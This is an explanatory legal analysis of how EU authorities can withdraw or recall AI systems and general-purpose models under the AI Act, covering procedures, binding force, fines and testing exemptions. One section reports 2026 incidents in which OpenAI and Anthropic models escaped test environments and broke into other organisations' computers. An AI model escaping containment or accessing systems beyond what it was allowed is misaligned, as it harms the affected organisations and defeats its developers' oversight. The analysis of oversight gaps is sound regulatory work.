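The national authority receives notice of the decision but cannot veto it. It is less clear how much of the Article 79 procedure applies when the Office acts. The Commission settles objections to a national ban, but if the Office bans a system, the Commission would be ruling on its own measure. It seems more sensible to read the notice as replacing the objection stage and to leave any dispute to the Court of Justice. The company keeps its right to a hearing under the 2019 regulation.

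The Office can investigate before it decides. It can order the Helsinki company to give access to the chatbot, explain how it works and preserve the relevant data. During an inspection, its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices, though they need a court's permission where national law requires it. If the company does not comply, the Office can also recover the full cost of its work from the company.

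A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must reply within four months, saying whether it intends to act and, if not, why. In the meantime, the national authority cannot order the Helsinki company to withdraw the chatbot, even if it is telling patients to stop taking their medicine. The authority can, however, act against deployers unrelated to the company, such as a clinic in its own country that uses the chatbot.

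The Office will also have a role before some of these products go on sale. Where the Act requires an outside body to assess a high-risk system, as it can for biometric systems, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and must entrust it to a notified body. The Office could therefore recall a product that a notified body had approved on the Commission's behalf.

### A chatbot that another company built on the model

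The Vienna company only rents the model, so a national authority would use the Article 79 procedure against its chatbot. Austria still had no such authority in early December 2026, but authorities in other countries where pharmacies use the chatbot could act against it in their own markets.

An authority may find it hard to investigate such a chatbot without information about the model that only the Helsinki company has. If it cannot get this information despite making all appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access under Article 75(3). The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. But this procedure covers only investigations of high-risk systems, and a pharmacy chatbot that answers simple questions may not be one.

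The Vienna chatbot could come under a different supervisor if the company modified the model. The European Commission explains that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) may become the provider of a new model. If the Vienna company became one, it would be the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and the case would move to the AI Office. An authority would have to decide whether this had happened before issuing an order, and the company might dispute it to gain time.

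An order against the Vienna chatbot would not affect the model, even if it applied throughout the EU. If fifty companies had built chatbots on the same faulty model, national authorities would have to act on each of the fifty products. They can instead ask the Commission to act against the model where that is necessary and proportionate, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out.

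| | The Helsinki chatbot | The Vienna chatbot | The Helsinki model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The AI Office | A national authority | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Main provisions | Articles 75, 75a and 79 | Article 79 | Articles 90 to 93 |
| Form of the measure | A decision to withdraw or recall | An order to withdraw or recall | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall |
| What stays available | The model and the Vienna chatbot | The model and the Helsinki chatbot | Possibly both chatbots, if they can switch to another model |

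### How the Commission builds a case against a model

Article 79 covers AI systems, so national authorities cannot use it to order a model off the market. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of model providers, and the AI Office carries out these tasks.

A case can start with an incident report, a request from a national authority or a complaint from a company that builds on the model. Mondaq expects complaints from these companies to become increasingly important. The Vienna company might notice a fault in the model before any official does, but it would be complaining about a supplier it depends on.

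A case can also start with an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least a simple majority of the members to agree. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but does not have to.

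The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. According to the Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and the provider must answer.

The first requests came in two sets on 29 August 2026. Mondaq reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Commission has not named any recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

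Next, the AI Office can test the model itself. Article 92 of the Act allows this for two purposes. The Office can check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if it has first found the information obtained under Article 91 insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of a model that the Act classes as having them, without that step. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

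*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to be given access to a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), its source code and the computers that host it. The European Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators tried. In the nerve agent case, evaluators could test the Helsinki model without its chatbot's filters, which would show whether the danger comes from the model itself.

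At each stage, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments to reduce that risk during the dialogue that precedes a request for measures. The Commission can make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The Helsinki company might avoid a withdrawal by promising to retrain the model to refuse questions about chemical weapons.

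If talks fail or the Commission skips them, it can request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists them in three points:

- Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
- Point (b) covers measures to mitigate a systemic risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
- Point (c) covers restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

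Christoph describes these powers as designed to escalate. The Commission has said it prefers to start with informal talks, but the Act does not require it to take every step. The Act also sets no time limit for evaluating a model or deciding what to request, so nobody can calculate how long a model case would take, as they can for a system under Article 79.

### Is a request binding?

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider withdraw a model. A request can ordinarily be declined, and some of the Act's wording supports that reading. Articles 91 and 92 also use "request", but unlike Article 93, they add that the provider "shall" supply what the Commission asks for. Article 75 refers to a "decision" to withdraw or recall an AI system, and Article 93 itself uses "by decision" for making commitments binding. Lawmakers therefore had clearer words for a binding order but did not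 use them for withdrawing a model.

The European Commission's own explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, makes a similar distinction. It lists "requiring" risk mitigation measures among the new powers, but "requesting" a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The difference in wording may be accidental, since Article 93 uses "request" for both.

Most commentators treat the power as binding. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes it as "requiring" corrective measures, and Christoph writes that the Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, uses the German word for ordering. A recital in the Act's preamble, which Springlex reproduces, also supports this view because it describes requests as a way to make providers' obligations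 enforceable. The obligations could hardly be enforceable if providers were free to ignore the requests.

The reading that a request under Article 93 is binding is more convincing, mainly because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. But a request is still weaker than an order under Article 79. If the provider refuses, Article 93 does not let the Commission impose its own ban, so the withdrawal depends on the provider carrying it out.

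The Commission has a more direct power in urgent cases, at least on paper. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation lets it order interim measures "by decision", including measures to keep a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. If the Helsinki company released a model that explained how to make nerve agents and had done nothing to assess that risk, the Commission could try to stop the company from supplying the model without waiting for a full investigation.

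A court may find this power unlawful, though none has ruled on the question. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures, and the implementing regulation's stated purpose is to set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that can lead to fines. A provider could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a power that the Act did not grant. The Commission could reply that interim measures are a normal part of such proceedings. The provider's argument seems stronger, because under EU law an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add to its essential content.

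The power is also limited in time, because Article 5(3) applies "before opening proceedings" for a fine. Read literally, this wording would end the Commission's power to order interim measures as soon as it opened a formal case, which is probably not what the Commission intended.

### What recalling a model would mean

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but its definition of "making available on the market" also covers models, as Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows. A request to restrict a model's supply therefore has a fairly definite meaning, while a request to withdraw or recall a model has to be interpreted by analogy with the definitions for systems.

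Withdrawal is easy to adapt. The Helsinki company would stop offering the model to new customers by refusing new accounts and closing any download page. Recall should mean taking the model away from customers who already have it. But the definition of recall for AI systems refers to those "made available to deployers", and many of a model's customers are not deployers. The Vienna company, for example, is a provider because it builds the model into its own product.

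Recall could be read to require only that the Helsinki company cut off the Vienna company's access, or more broadly to require that it try to get the model removed from every product that contains it. The difference hardly matters when the model runs on the Helsinki company's servers, because the Vienna chatbot stops answering when access ends unless it can switch to another model. It matters much more if the Vienna company has installed its own copy of the model on the pharmacies' computers.

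The Commission has not settled the question. In its 2025 questions and answers, it listed "recalling the model from the market" among its powers, a phrase that mixes recall with withdrawal. A careful Commission would avoid relying on either word and list the steps it wants, such as ending access by a certain date and asking customers to delete their copies.

### The missing Article 55

Point (a) of Article 93(1) mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. Article 53 sets out the duties of all model providers, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure the models, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents.

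The omission of Article 55 may be deliberate. Point (b) deals with systemic risk separately and sets a higher bar, because the Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation. Lawmakers may have wanted evidence from the model itself before officials told a company how to make it safer. They had not forgotten Article 55, since they mentioned it in Article 91, on information requests.

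But the two points leave a gap. Suppose the Helsinki company fails to report a serious incident. Point (a) does not cover that duty, and a late report is not the kind of systemic risk that point (b) addresses. On a literal reading, the Commission could fine the company but could not use point (a) to request that it comply, though it could get much of the same information through Article 91.

Other accounts of Article 93 do not mention the gap. Christoph summarises it as a power to make providers comply with their obligations, and Cornelißen's summary is similar and does not exclude Article 55. The recital also refers to compliance with "the obligations" in general. But a recital cannot easily add an article to a list in the law itself, so a provider would have a good argument for reading the list literally.

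### Does a withdrawal need an earlier finding?

Point (c) contains no condition of its own, which makes it unclear what the Commission has to establish before it requests a withdrawal.

On the broadest reading, the Commission only has to show that the withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate", the general condition at the start of Article 93(1). The article's structure supports this reading, because point (b) expressly requires an evaluation and lawmakers could have repeated that requirement in point (c) if they had wanted it there. Similarly, the Commission says in its own explanation that the Office may use its powers where technical dialogues "are not sufficient", and does not mention an earlier finding.

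On a narrower reading, withdrawal is a stronger remedy for the problems in points (a) and (b), so the Commission must first establish one of them. Christoph takes roughly this view, describing withdrawal as the most extreme measure available to the Office once it identifies non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. Mondaq also presents restricting a model's availability as a late step for serious cases. The recital supports this reading because it lists withdrawal among the ways to enforce providers' obligations.

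The difference could decide how quickly the Commission can act. Suppose a university publishes convincing tests showing that the Helsinki model gives workable instructions for a nerve agent. On the broad reading, the Commission could request a withdrawal based on those tests. On the strictest version of the narrow reading, it would first have to consult the Board, get access to the model and carry out its own evaluation. It could not avoid these steps by citing a breach of Article 55, because point (a) does not mention that article.

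The most plausible answer lies between the two. The Commission should have to identify a breach or a systemic risk, because a withdrawal cannot be "necessary" without a problem to solve. But point (c) does not require the Commission to get its evidence from its own evaluation, or to try a milder measure first. The Commission would still be wise to evaluate the model if time allowed, since a provider that stands to lose its EU market would probably challenge the evidence.

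The same condition protects providers from withdrawals over minor failings. If the Helsinki company had not published its summary of training content, it would be in breach of Article 53, but it could write one within weeks. A withdrawal would be hard to justify unless the company kept refusing to publish one.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice have promised

Article 20 does not cover models, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly makes up for this. Independent experts drew up the code with the AI Office's support, and it describes how model providers can meet their duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk.

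Companies that sign the chapter commit to go ahead with developing, supplying or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce them before it continues. It may have to hold the model back, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. It must then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

This is broader than Article 20 in one respect, because a company may have to withdraw a model that poses too high a risk even if it breaks no rule. But the company both writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk. The Helsinki company could decide that its model's answers about nerve agents add little to what anyone can find in a library, and keep selling the model. If the AI Office disagreed, it would have to use its powers under the Act.

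Signing the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but, unlike following an official technical standard, it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Act originally let the Commission approve the Code by an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that option because, according to the European Union, codes with such limited effect did not need it. A company that broke its promise to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore not automatically break the Act, though the Commission could use the broken promise as evidence that the company had failed to mitigate the risk under Article 55.

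According to Christoph, the signatories of the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. Meta still has to meet its duties under the Act, and must show in another way that it does. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

### Older models

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for them.

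If the Helsinki company released its model in June 2025, the Commission could not request compliance with duties that do not yet apply. It is less clear whether the Commission could act on a systemic risk. Its powers to investigate such risks under Article 92 and to request safeguards under point (b) of Article 93(1) do not depend on a breach. The Commission could argue that it may already use these powers on an older model, and perhaps even request a withdrawal under point (c). The company would reply that lawmakers gave it until 2027 to prepare, and that early enforcement would take that time away.

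The delay does not apply to a chatbot that runs on an older model. The prohibitions and transparency rules cover the chatbot as an AI system, so the AI Office could withdraw the chatbot in December 2026 even if it could do nothing about the model until August 2027.

### Would the AI Office use the power?

The Commission has publicly raised the possibility of a recall. On 11 September 2026, a journalist at its daily briefing asked about a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to Cornelißen, who quotes the news agency AFP. Regnier added that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

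Regnier did not mention that the Commission requests a withdrawal and the provider carries it out. His answer suggests that the Commission believes it has this power and wants providers to know it, though a spokesman's answer does not settle what the law means. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. He considers a recall unlikely and points out that a restriction could be much narrower. For example, a provider might have to leave certain versions or functions out of its EU service.

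The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the unit responsible had 36 staff. A month later, the Office sent its copyright and transparency requests to more than 30 companies, whose answers it must review. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has also made the Office responsible for many AI systems.

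The implementing regulation lets the Commission use outside experts in evaluations, either by keeping a list to call on or by appointing members of the scientific panel directly. The Commission must check their independence from AI companies, including any contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. Christoph warns that few people outside the companies are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and that those who are may well have worked for one of those companies recently.

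The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that it will start with investigations. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The team that handled them was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases. As a small unit enforcing a new law, the AI Office is more likely to seek binding commitments from a provider than to begin with a contested withdrawal, unless an incident leaves it little choice.

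## Does the power reach models that have not been released?

The power probably does not reach a model that its developer is still training or testing and has never supplied to anyone else. Withdrawal and recall apply to products on the market, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes most work on a model before it reaches the market. It is less clear whether the power reaches a model that a company uses only internally. The power can reach a model that is already on sale when a test goes wrong.

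These distinctions became important in summer 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. By early December, the Commission had questioned both companies and was reportedly planning formal proceedings.

### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Suppose the Helsinki company finishes training a successor to its model in March and tests it until June. Until then, the company doesn't have to draw up the Act's technical documentation for the new model, and the Commission can't order its withdrawal because it isn't on the market yet.

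Under the scope provisions reproduced in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and any work it does cover must comply with other EU law.

Excluding tests makes sense for most products because any harm is usually confined to the test site. A prototype heater that catches fire, for example, might burn down the laboratory. But a model with an internet connection can do harm far away before its developer has decided whether to sell it.

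The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*. This exclusion applies to the model itself, whereas Article 2(8) excludes the activity. Article 93 covers only general-purpose models, so if the Helsinki company's successor model does not yet legally count as one, the Commission cannot make a request about it under that article.

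Duties such as adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity apply only once a company has placed a model on the market, but a model can become dangerous before then. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap.

Recital 97 in the Act's preamble describes the exclusion more narrowly than the definition does, limiting it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping before release. If the Helsinki company's accountants also used the new model to prepare its tax returns, research would not be the model's only purpose. But the definition omits the word "sole", and it would probably prevail over the recital.

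### Models that never leave the company

AI companies often use a model themselves long before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. A company may also keep a model permanently for its own use, for instance to help develop the next one.

Recital 97 deals with part of this. The rule that a company places its model on the market by selling a product built on it also applies if the company puts that product into service itself. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that an exception applies only if three conditions are met:

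- The provider uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others.
- The use does not affect people's rights.
- The model does not have systemic risk.

The Helsinki company could therefore use a small model to sort its own invoices without taking on a model provider's duties, but the exception would not cover a model with systemic risk, even for a harmless task.

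This seems to bring the most capable internal models within the Act, but there are two difficulties. First, "putting into service" for a provider's own use means use in the EU, so the rule applies more clearly to a model used by engineers in Helsinki than to one used by engineers in California.

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A company could argue that lawmakers deliberately left out internal use of models. The Commission would answer that recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider puts into service an AI system built on it, though recitals are not legally binding.

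Pistillo's reading reconciles most of these provisions. On that reading, Article 2(8) excludes work done before any deployment, internal or external. The Act applies once a company uses a model or system internally, unless the company developed it specifically for scientific research and development and uses it for nothing else. The tests from March to June would therefore be exempt, but the Act would apply once the Helsinki company's staff started using the model for ordinary work.

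Pistillo presents this as a way to make the provisions fit together and calls the question open. The Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally.

The reading is sensible, but it leaves much unclear. For example, using a model to write code for the next one is both ordinary work for an AI company and research. If it counts as scientific research, the exemption could cover one of the uses that most worries safety researchers.

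### Two sets of incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's live systems. The Next Web reported that two models were involved, including Sol, OpenAI's flagship.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation. According to KultureGeek, a French technology site, a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given them access to the real internet.

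Some of the models in these incidents may already have been released, although commentators often treat them all as unreleased. Zhang Ying, for example, describes the models that escaped as being under internal test with no planned release, but a flagship is normally a product that a company already sells. The Anthropic models were also a mixture of Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Commission would need to establish which models were on the EU market on the day of each incident, because Article 2(8) excludes only work done before a model enters the market.

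### From talks to possible proceedings

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to officials quoted by The Indian Express after a briefing on 31 July. The officials said they were in contact with the companies and would consider whether to follow up more formally. The Commission could not yet use the Act's powers over model providers, which began on 2 August.

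The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that it asked, among other security questions, whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

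Reports give different dates for the requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the AI Office sent them on 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because it was a Monday, while 29 August was a Saturday. Zhang Ying also describes 29 August as the day Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported that the Commission had first used its powers "this week", is consistent with that sequence.

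On 9 October, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that Virkkunen's remarks there covered incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, as well as the two companies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests specifically about the incidents public on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily insufficient. Virkkunen spoke in Dublin the same day about requests for information, but she did not name the companies, and the topics she listed match those of the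 August requests.

The Commission sent the requests about the incidents in October, according to Bloomberg. It wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek.

KultureGeek adds that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The two requests may have been the general one in August and the specific one in October. The news site Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was already reviewing more than 30 companies' replies to the August requests, so the November replies probably answered the October one.

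On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

Some earlier headlines called this an investigation, which it was in the ordinary sense of the word. Opening proceedings is a separate legal step, and the Commission had not announced that step against either company by 4 December. A request for information is also not a finding that anyone broke the law. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that the rules for proceedings have been in force since 10 August. They let a company see the Commission's file and respond to preliminary findings before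 any fine.

### "The Act doesn't cover testing"

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also called it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

OpenAI didn't put its agents into service at Hugging Face when they escaped and broke in, because it neither supplied them to the company nor intended the break-in. It also didn't place the models on the market by losing control of them, since that was not a commercial supply.

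The argument is weaker for models already on sale. Article 2(8) excludes work done on a model "prior to" its release, but not every later test of that model. If Sol was available in the EU in July, its provider already had duties for it, and further testing would not suspend them. OpenAI could still claim that it was testing a new model derived from Sol. The Commission would then have to decide whether the changes were large enough to produce a separate model, which is unclear from the public reports.

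### "The Act applies once a model escapes"

Speaking anonymously to Euronews, a Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the rules in the testing phase. But the official said the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident had affected customers in the EU. The Commission apparently compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

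This position would protect people better than Scannell's, but it is hard to find in the Act. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has released the model, and the article makes no exception for tests that cause harm. The official's reference to an impact on the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes a significant impact on the Union market. But that definition describes a kind of risk and does not extend the Act to models that Article 2(8) excludes.

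The official's best support is the rule that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, since the Anthropic models were connected to the real internet. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A trial of the Lyon company's CV program at a real employer would be an example. A test that reaches real computers by mistake doesn't fit that definition well, and the rule refers to systems rather than models.

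The Act also applies to some AI systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. An official might argue that an attack on a European customer's data is such an output, but the preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, and neither company intended the attacks.

Biosafety rules apply inside the laboratory, before a virus leaks, because containing the virus is part of the laboratory's job. If the AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers, the Commission has a better argument, because it doesn't need to claim that the escape itself brought the models within the law.

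### The duty to assess risks during development

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. Virkkunen has likewise said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48.

The main support for applying the power to unreleased models is Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks these providers must address. Both risks are present when a model breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company.

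The Code of Practice is more explicit about unreleased models. Pistillo quotes its commitment to take measures throughout a model's life, including development before release. Both companies have signed the Code, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law to models that the law excludes.

A duty in Article 55 cannot apply where Article 2(8) excludes the Act's application. The two provisions can be reconciled if the duty depends on a release. Once the Helsinki company releases its successor model, the Commission can ask whether the company properly assessed the risks of developing it, including any escape in April. Companies would then have to take care during testing because they would have to answer for it later. But if the company abandons the model in May without releasing it, the duty may never arise.

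The Commission could try to close that gap by relying on a company's other models. The Helsinki company already provides one model with systemic risk, so it arguably must assess the dangers of developing the next. This reading would cover almost every leading AI company. But it is bold, because the next model does not yet meet the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 concerns risks from models that do.

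The argument for the Commission's power is much stronger for a model already on the EU market, because Article 2(8) is no longer an obstacle and Article 55 applies directly. The Commission could also ask about a failed test of an unreleased model if the test showed that the company had underestimated similar risks in a model on sale. Its requests for information are therefore easier to defend than a claim to supervise all testing.

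The July incidents happened after the duties for model providers had begun but before the Commission could enforce them, which could still complicate a case. The Commission would have a simpler case if it could show that a company's risk assessments were still inadequate after 2 August.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, which is some evidence that the Act matters here. OpenAI did not thereby concede that the Act applied to every model involved, since a company has good reason to report an incident even when it is unsure whether it must.

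### What would be left to withdraw?

Suppose the Helsinki company's unreleased successor model escapes during a test and breaks into a Dutch hospital's records. A withdrawal or recall would achieve nothing, because the company has no customers for the model and no download page to close. Stopping the test and securing the hospital's systems would help, but a measure that concerns supply to customers does neither.

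| The model's situation | Do the duties for models apply? | What a withdrawal could do |
|---|---|---|
| In training or testing, never released | Probably not | Remove it from nobody; at most, prevent a later release |
| Used only by the provider's staff in the EU | Disputed, with a stronger case if it has systemic risk | Unclear, because the provider supplies it to nobody else |
| On sale only outside the EU | Generally not | Prevent a later release in the EU |
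| On sale in the EU and being tested again | Yes | Take it away from EU customers while tests continue |

The closest the Commission could come to withdrawing an unreleased model would be to keep it off the market, through a request under Article 93 or an interim measure. Such a measure could make sense if the Helsinki company announced that it would launch the successor next Monday without fixing the weakness. The company would argue that its model was exempt until Monday. Even if the Commission won, the measure would only block the launch, and the company could continue testing.

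The Commission could order the withdrawal of a model that is already on sale, but this would often not address the danger from its unreleased successor. If the successor escaped because its test network was badly designed, withdrawing the older model would not fix that network, and the Commission would struggle to show that the withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate", as Article 93 requires. It would have a stronger case if the older model could break into other systems when ordinary customers used it.

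Measures aimed at the testing itself would fit better. The Commission could ask the company to separate test networks from the internet, watch the agents while they run, make sure staff can halt a test at once, and let outsiders check these arrangements. Where the duties apply, it could request these measures as risk mitigation after evaluating the model, or accept them as binding commitments. It could also use Article 91 to demand incident records and then check whether the company had made the changes it promised.

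For a model outside the Act, the Commission has to rely on cooperation, which can be slow even with a company willing to talk. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web.

Other laws may reach the harm more directly. Article 2(8) does not exempt developers from them, and computer intrusion laws apply whether or not the intruding software is on the market. Zhang Ying points out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes. Applying those laws to a company is harder, because many require intent and the company may not have known what its agents were doing. A legal non-profit is testing a similar argument in San Francisco, where it has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

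## What if the provider refuses, or the order is wrong?

A provider that ignores an order risks a fine and, if the order came from the AI Office, a further charge for every day of delay. Authorities can also take action against dealers and, if the risk is serious, have a website blocked. The Commission has fewer options against a model provider outside the EU. A provider that thinks an order is wrong can challenge it in court, but must normally obey it in the meantime.

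### How large the fines can be

Article 99 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*) sets maximum fines for AI systems and leaves the detailed rules to national law. Article 101 covers fines for models, and only the Commission can impose them. For most companies, each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The last column shows the maximum for a company with €2 billion in turnover.

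| Breach | Maximum fine | At €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| Breach of an operator's listed duties, or of the transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority about a system | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| A model provider's breach, or its refusal of a measure requested under Article 93 | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |

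Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of its two figures. If the Antwerp company behind the undressing website has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine is €280,000, less than one month's revenue. A fine that small may not deter it, so the Dutch authority would have to rely mainly on getting the website offline. Article 101 has no such rule for small model providers, although their fines must still be proportionate.

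Article 99 does not list disobeying an Article 79 order as a separate offence. A national authority could fine the provider for the original breach, but national law determines whether it could also fine the provider for refusing. The AI Office has a clearer power over the systems it supervises, because the Omnibus lets it fine a company for failing to comply with its decisions.

Intent also matters more when fining model providers. The Commission can fine them only for an intentional or negligent breach, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, whereas Article 99 treats intent as one factor in setting the fine. In *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, Freshfields expects fine proceedings to be more predictable for model providers because they deal with a single authority.

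### Can the fine grow each day?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, lets the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments if a company does not carry out corrective action, which includes a recall, for a system the Office supervises. These payments grow for as long as the company refuses to comply. The maximum per day is 5 percent of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The sensible reading is 5 percent of an average day's turnover, because otherwise a company could owe a full year's turnover after 20 days.

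For the €2 billion company, the maximum would be about €274,000 a day. After 219 days, the total would reach €60 million, the same as the maximum fine for most breaches.

The Act does not provide daily penalties for national authorities to impose, but Article 99 lets member states add other enforcement measures. A company could therefore face daily penalties in one country and only a fine in another.

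The Commission probably can't impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 sets out how to fix the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment", but it gives the Commission the power to impose only fines. The Commission's implementing regulation also mentions periodic payments in its rules on time limits, but a court would expect a clearer legal basis for a penalty.

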